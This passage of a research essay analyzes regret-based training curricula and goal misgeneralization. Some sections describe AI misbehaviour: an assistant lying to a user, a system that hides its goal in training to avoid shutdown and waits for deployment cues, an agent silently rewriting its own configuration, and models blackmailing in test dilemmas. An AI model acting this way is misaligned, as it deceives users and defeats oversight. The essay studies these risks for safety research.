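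The results in Cheese on a Dish depend heavily on inductive bias. The agent's input consists of several layers, each a map of the maze. The researchers put the cheese in one layer and the dish in six to make the dish more attractive. With the dish in only one layer, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even when few levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. So domain randomization does not always fail when such levels are rare, and it failed in the six-layer version partly because the researchers had made the proxy easier to learn.

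High average returns can also hide weaknesses. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested agents with the cheese in 122 different positions in a single maze. Agents trained with more advanced methods generally found it in more positions, but some still did badly in certain ones.

When the draw contains no distinguishing levels, robust PLR cannot find any, and neither can ACCEL with the edits described above. A version of ACCEL whose edits could also move the cheese to a random tile, or swap the numbers of keys and chests, did prevent the failure in this setting. The edits explain this result more than regret does. In the cheese tasks, a random move nearly always produces a distinguishing level, so even a designer that ignored regret would have produced many.

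Choosing levels by low return (the maximin objective) instead of high regret did not work. Agents trained this way with robust PLR and two versions of ACCEL did badly even in ordinary levels of Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests. For most training mixtures in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels had no path to the cheese, so the agent could learn nothing from them. Among randomly drawn ordinary levels, 18% had no path.

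### Why ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests

The most important adverse result comes from Keys and Chests, where the adaptive method ACCEL, using estimated regret, did worse than domain randomization.

The regret estimate goes wrong because it treats the best return so far as the best return possible. In Cheese in the Corner, a single lucky run is enough to correct it. If a mouse heading for the corner happens to run into the cheese, the designer records a return near 1, and the mouse's usual failures then count as regret. In Keys and Chests, a distinguishing level has only three chests, and an agent collecting keys is unlikely to open all three by luck. If it usually opens one and has never opened more, its estimated regret is close to 0 although its true regret is close to 2, so the designer drops the level.

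Domain randomization at least still presents distinguishing levels at their natural rate. ACCEL's edits seem to have made the error worse, because they multiplied the levels that the estimate wrongly favoured. Robust PLR, which cannot edit levels, erred less.

The same designer succeeded in the same task when it had the exact optimum, so the failure came from the estimate. This is a serious weakness for a safety method, because the estimate is least reliable where the agent has never found the intended behaviour, and an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal may never find it.

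PAIRED may not avoid the problem either. If the agent and the antagonist both head for the corner, the estimated regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test PAIRED, but Mead and colleagues found a similar failure of capability. In mazes where the agent sometimes needs a key to unlock a door, PAIRED's agents did extremely poorly on test levels that required the key. The researchers attribute this to the antagonist not having learned to use the key either.

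### Better ways to estimate regret

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that common estimates of regret are poor. They tested two estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task, on 2,500 levels spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC uses the best return seen so far, while positive value loss measures how often and how far the agent does better than it expected. Neither reliably identified levels that the agent could solve only sometimes, and MaxMC rose slightly with the agent's success rate. Agents therefore spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

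Rutherford and colleagues then scored each level by the agent's failure rate and allowed only solvable levels, which comes close to using true regret. Agents trained this way were about as robust as those trained with the best method in the study. This agrees with the solver results in Keys and Chests, which also suggest that regret is a good criterion when the designer can measure it.

Their remedy was to stop estimating regret and choose levels by "learnability", $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate in the level. This outperformed robust PLR and ACCEL in their experiments, and other researchers have since adopted it. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) use learnability to guide a language model that writes training levels for the game Craftax. Their agents' average return was 17% higher than with the strongest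 alternative.

A designer that follows learnability, though, would tend to pass over the levels where the wrong goal does the most damage. A mouse that always goes to the corner might find the cheese in 2% of its attempts at some distinguishing level. The learnability there is only 0.02, against a maximum of 0.25 for a level it solves half the time. The designer might still catch the problem early in training, while the agent's behaviour is mixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability in the context of goal misgeneralization.

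Mead and colleagues kept regret as the target but proposed another way to estimate it, maximised negative advantage (MNA). It uses the agent's value function, which predicts future reward. At each step of a run, MNA takes the most optimistic prediction from the following steps, counting any reward collected along the way, and subtracts the reward the agent actually obtained. A high score means that the agent was in a promising position and failed to use it. MNA doesn't need a run with a high return to make this estimate. But because the predictions may be too optimistic, it gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved.

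The test used the mazes with a key and a locked door. Randomly drawn mazes seldom require the key, so the designer has to identify the rare levels where the usual strategy fails, much as it must with distinguishing levels. The figures are average success rates on eight hand-designed mazes that require the key, over eight training runs.

| Designer | With MaxMC | With MNA |
|---|---|---|
| PLR | 0.29 | 0.84 |
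| ACCEL | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Domain randomization, which chooses levels at random, scored 0.52. PLR did worse than this with the old estimate, as ACCEL did in Keys and Chests, but better with the new one.

The improvement did not carry over to Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked tiles. ACCEL solved 51% of the test levels with MaxMC and only 21% with MNA, while PLR solved 36% with either. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC works better when a large share of the solvable random levels are already hard. *TRACED* (2025) instead adds a term to positive value loss for errors in predicting how the environment will change. It proves a tighter limit on the estimate's worst-case error if the new term has the right weight, but another part of the error remains.

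None of these results involve an agent with a wrong goal. MNA might suit that case, because a mouse that expects a reward in the corner and gets none would produce a high score. But if the mouse has never found the cheese in that level, MNA sets the score to zero, and the designer ignores the level, as it did in Keys and Chests.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the 2025 experiments or tested regret-based training against goal misgeneralization outside grid worlds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions the comparison in its related work section. A more demanding test would be feasible, since *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

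## What the guarantee assumes, and whether open-ended systems meet it

The second theorem limits how much return an agent loses under any mixture of levels, provided they all belong to the level space. Suppose a fraction $\delta$ of what the agent meets in deployment lies outside that space. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the limit on its average loss rises from $\varepsilon$ to

$$(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon+\delta.$$

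If $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 5% of situations fall outside the space, the limit is almost 0.06, and 0.05 of that comes from situations the designer could not have built.

### Situations outside the level space

Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. Its user, Alice, always met her friends in restaurants, so it learned to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings wherever she prefers. When the pandemic comes and she asks for a video call, it persuades her to go to a restaurant by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. The absence of a pandemic was a "fixed" feature, meaning it never varied in training. Other examples are the absence of a major world war and cheap clean water in rich countries. Shah and colleagues also worry that a change in one such feature could make a few AI systems fail, and that those failures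 would push the world even further from the conditions the other systems trained on.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the designer has found them. They hope that simulators and world models, which are neural networks that learn to predict how an environment responds to actions, will make this possible. A world model could widen the level space considerably because it might generate features that developers had not specified, such as a pandemic.

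The model would also have to get the consequences right. If it wrongly allows a shortcut, the best achievable return in that level goes up, and so does the regret of every agent that ignores the shortcut. A designer looking for high regret would then favor levels with such mistakes. A larger space is also harder to search, and Rutherford and colleagues found that common estimates of regret already do poorly in small ones.

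If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that developers may need another approach, such as an agent that asks an expert when a situation looks unfamiliar. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the training data and deferring to a human when they disagree. That could work for features nobody thought to vary, but a system that acts only when all its models agree may ask for help too often to be useful.

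### Errors in the reward

Even if the designer could simulate the pandemic in training, this would help only if the reward counted a video call as a success. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably distinguishes levels, but concede that in practice it may be wrong in such corner cases.

Regret-based training can make an error of this kind much worse. Suppose that one maze in 10,000 has a bug that gives a reward of 1 for standing in the corner and nothing for reaching the cheese. Under domain randomization, a mouse that always goes for the cheese loses 0.0001 in average return, which is too little to matter. But its measured regret in the faulty maze is 1, the highest possible, so a regret-seeking designer will keep choosing that maze until the mouse learns to go to the corner. The theorem still holds, because it treats whatever the code rewards as the intended goal. The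 damage may stay in the faulty mazes if the mouse can recognize them, but otherwise it will spread to ordinary ones.

The best reply is that this designer would also help developers find the bug. Faulty levels would collect in its store, where someone could inspect them, whereas domain randomization would leave them scattered among thousands of sound ones. This works only if a person can tell that the reward is wrong, which is easy when the agent is rewarded for reaching cheese and much harder when it is rewarded for writing a long piece of software. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage safe behaviour despite this, but they don't yet have such a method.

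### Levels the agent cannot tell apart

The theorem also assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show what can happen when it can't. In their example, some levels are T-shaped corridors with the goal at one of the two ends, and the agent can't see which. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. Other levels are ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0.

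If the agent turns left with probability $p$, its regret is $2(1-p)$ when the goal is on the left and $2p$ when it is on the right. The larger of the two is smallest at $p=\tfrac12$, where both equal 1. Without more information, a worst-case regret of at least 1 is therefore unavoidable.

In the ordinary mazes, regret can never exceed 0.9. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes and fails in every ordinary maze, for example by running to the wrong corner, therefore has a maximum regret of 1 and counts as a minimax-regret policy. At equilibrium, the designer presents each T-maze half the time and never presents an ordinary maze, although the agent can only improve in the ordinary ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a version of their theorem for partly hidden levels, but it adds the unavoidable regret to the limit, and here that amount alone exceeds the highest regret possible in an ordinary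 maze. Choosing levels by learnability would not help either, because an agent that guesses succeeds half the time, which gives the T-mazes the highest possible learnability score.

Beukman and colleagues' algorithm, ReMiDi, plays the regret game in rounds. After the first round, it freezes the agent's behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that can arise in the levels the designer chose, and it removes those levels from the designer's options. In the next round, the designer looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels. In the example, the first round fixes how the agent guesses in the T-mazes, and the second trains it in ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the original minimax-regret guarantee and never increases the largest regret among the levels not yet chosen. In experiments with high unavoidable regret, ReMiDi did significantly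 better than standard regret-based training.

However, the frozen behaviour means that if an ordinary maze starts out looking exactly like a T-maze, the agent has to keep guessing there. The full procedure also runs until the designer has chosen every level, which is infeasible in a large space, and Beukman and colleagues present ReMiDi as a proof of concept. The goal misgeneralization experiments avoided the whole problem by letting the mouse see the entire maze.

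Hidden information causes a different problem when it concerns chance events. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car on roads where ice is rare and hard to spot. A curriculum that keeps selecting icy roads gives the car useful practice but also teaches it that ice is common. Suppose driving fast earns a reward of 1 on a dry road and −10 on ice, while driving slowly earns 0.5 on either. If 1% of roads are icy, driving fast earns 0.89 on average and is the better choice. If half of the training roads are icy, driving fast averages −4.5, so the car learns to drive slowly even on dry roads.

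The distortion disappears if the car can see the ice, as long as training includes every condition that occurs in reality. It also disappears if the designer lets ice occur at random at its true rate, but then the car rarely practises on it. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, still puts the car in the unusual situations that the curriculum selects, but trains it to act on the real odds of ice. At each step, SAMPLR draws a possible state of the road according to the real odds given what the car has observed so far, and simulates the next state and reward from there.

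In two test domains, SAMPLR produced robust policies where the regret-based method PLR failed because of the distortion. But SAMPLR requires developers to know how often the chance events occur, and much of the appeal of minimax regret was that it didn't require this.

### Agents that behave well only in training

Shah and colleagues describe two very capable systems that behave identically in training. One does the task as intended. The other has a different goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it acts badly, so it behaves well for as long as that is a risk. Even with a correct reward, both have the same regret in training, and the developers cannot tell from their behaviour which one they have.

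The deceptive system can escape the theorem only if deployment differs from every level in the level space in some way the system can detect. In the theorem, a policy is a function from the level and the current state to action probabilities, so if deployment presents a level from the space, the policy acts there exactly as it would in training. If its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level of the space, the same limit applies in deployment, whatever the system's goal is. If some level in the space contained the cue that the system uses to recognize deployment, the system would misbehave there too, and its regret would be too high to meet the theorem's condition.

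A capable system may easily find cues that distinguish deployment from training. A news report from after its training might be enough, or a working history months longer than any training episode. The level space would have to contain copies of deployment good enough to fool the system. A real designer also has a harder job than the ideal one in the theorem. If the system behaves perfectly until it sees one particular cue, its regret is zero in all the neighbouring levels, so nothing leads the designer towards the cue.

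The tolerance $\varepsilon$ also allows occasional failures. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a system that misbehaves at random in 1% of episodes stays within $\varepsilon=0.01$, even though it would fail about 10,000 times over a million episodes.

Shah and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, to catch such systems. A system that deceives its developers must "know" that they would disapprove of its actions, and its computations might reveal this. But they note that training against interpretability tools could produce a system whose deception the tools can't detect.

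A recent experiment with language models bears on a more ordinary version of the question, how far good behaviour in training scenarios carries over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

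But training on such cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised *users* on ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the original tests and better on an older version of the audit. Adding more varied instructions and unused tools to the reinforcement learning environments also helped a little.

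Most of these experiments had the model imitate good answers, and none selected scenarios by regret. They still give some reason to doubt a designer that finds one failure and fills the training set with close variants of it, as ACCEL does. The agent may learn to behave well in those variants but in few other scenarios.

### Systems without a fixed objective

So far the agent has had one intended goal and a level space with fixed limits. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, are interested in systems that keep producing new things, and they define them from the point of view of an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or game strategies, and the observer tries to predict them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$.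 The system is novel if some later artifact is always harder to predict from what the observer knew at time $t$:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence makes any given later artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable to an observer. A television that shows random noise is not open-ended, because it offers nothing new once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

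By this definition, an adaptive curriculum may be open-ended only for a while. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that trained on a curriculum drawn from 25 billion possible tasks. It kept acquiring new abilities, but the novelty began to level off after about a month. Sustaining that novelty would take a richer set of tasks and a more capable agent. But each time the level space grows, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the new levels until the agent has low regret in them too.

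Hughes and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the risks of open-ended systems that act in the world. They add that such systems often have no well-defined objective for developers to modify.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this central to their argument that safety work must come before deployment. If a system has no fixed objective, aligning it with human values cannot simply mean matching its behaviour to a reward. They also argue that a safety check may not stay valid, because a system can pass it while its outputs carry little risk and later produce riskier ones. Their formal condition describes this possibility but does not show how likely it is. A system could in principle keep producing new outputs that are all harmless.

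The examples come from existing agents that are not fully open-ended. In one reported case, an agent running on OpenClaw set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. A safety check on the first day would have tested an agent with different instructions. The theorem has the same limitation because it covers only a finished policy. It does not cover an agent that keeps learning, such as the tree-chopping agent, whose problems began as it improved.

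Regret is undefined without a reward, because it is the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's own return, and both are sums of rewards. Developers could reward novelty, but low regret would then mean only that the system's output is about as novel as it can be, whether or not anyone wants it. A curriculum with a fixed reward is narrower than an open-ended system, because the definition of success stays the same even if the tasks keep changing, as they did for MEDAL-ADR.

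In a January talk, *Open-Ended Discovery via Setter-Solver Games*, Dennis (2026) presented three methods in which one player sets tasks for another. PAIRED deals with setters that can pose impossible tasks. ReMiDi keeps training until the agent cannot improve on any task without getting worse at another. Rational Policy Gradient extends the approach to games that are not purely competitive, and stops the setter from producing opponents that sabotage themselves. The abstract describes these methods as groundwork for open-ended discovery and does not mention goal misgeneralization. Safety is more prominent in his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The profile, *Michael Dennis*, lists his current interests as safe and controllable open-ended systems and the study of how to specify problems.

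### Regret-based curricula for language models

Regret-based curricula have already been applied to language models that act as agents. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single language model in environments that it designs itself. As designer, the model writes each environment as a Python program with a reward function, and adds a hint. As agent, it plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The difference between the two average returns is the estimate of regret, so the agent with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. There is no regret if the agent succeeds without the hint, or if it fails even with it. The estimate makes up 40% of the designer's reward, and the rest favours environments that the agent wins 40% to 60% of the time.

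SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and reasoning from 50.2 to 58.3. The best fixed set of environments reached 53.0. When Liu and colleagues replaced the regret-based reward with one based on how far the agent's success differed from its recent average, the score was 55.9. The designer also needed documents from a large text collection as inspiration. Without them, it once wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

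This is good evidence that regret can guide training well beyond grid worlds, but the benchmarks measure capability and do not test for proxy goals. SPADE also makes it harder to ensure that the reward is right, because the model being trained writes the code that computes its own reward. Automatic checks establish that the games run and, in tasks that use software tools, that some tool can meet each success criterion, but a task can pass these checks and still reward something no person would want.

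However, the hints may have an advantage over PAIRED's antagonist, which can share the agent's wrong goal. A hint that explains what earns the reward could lead the agent to pursue the right goal, and the difference in return would then reveal the wrong one. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

SPADE's gains also give weight to the objection that adaptive curricula in general may add capability faster than they correct goals. For example, if a better curriculum halved the share of situations in which an agent pursues the wrong goal, but the agent's extra skill tripled the damage it does in each, the expected damage would rise by half.

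Abdel Sadek and colleagues can reply that stronger designers find more failures. In their experiments, the more advanced methods generally left less goal misgeneralization, although ACCEL's failure in Keys and Chests was a serious exception. But these experiments compared designers, while the objection is about agents that become more capable. In SPADE, the designer and agent are the same model, so they improve together. That supports the reply, but the two may also share a misunderstanding of the goal. To test the objection properly, researchers would need to train increasingly capable agents with the same kind of curriculum, then measure how often each one pursues the proxy and how much harm that causes.
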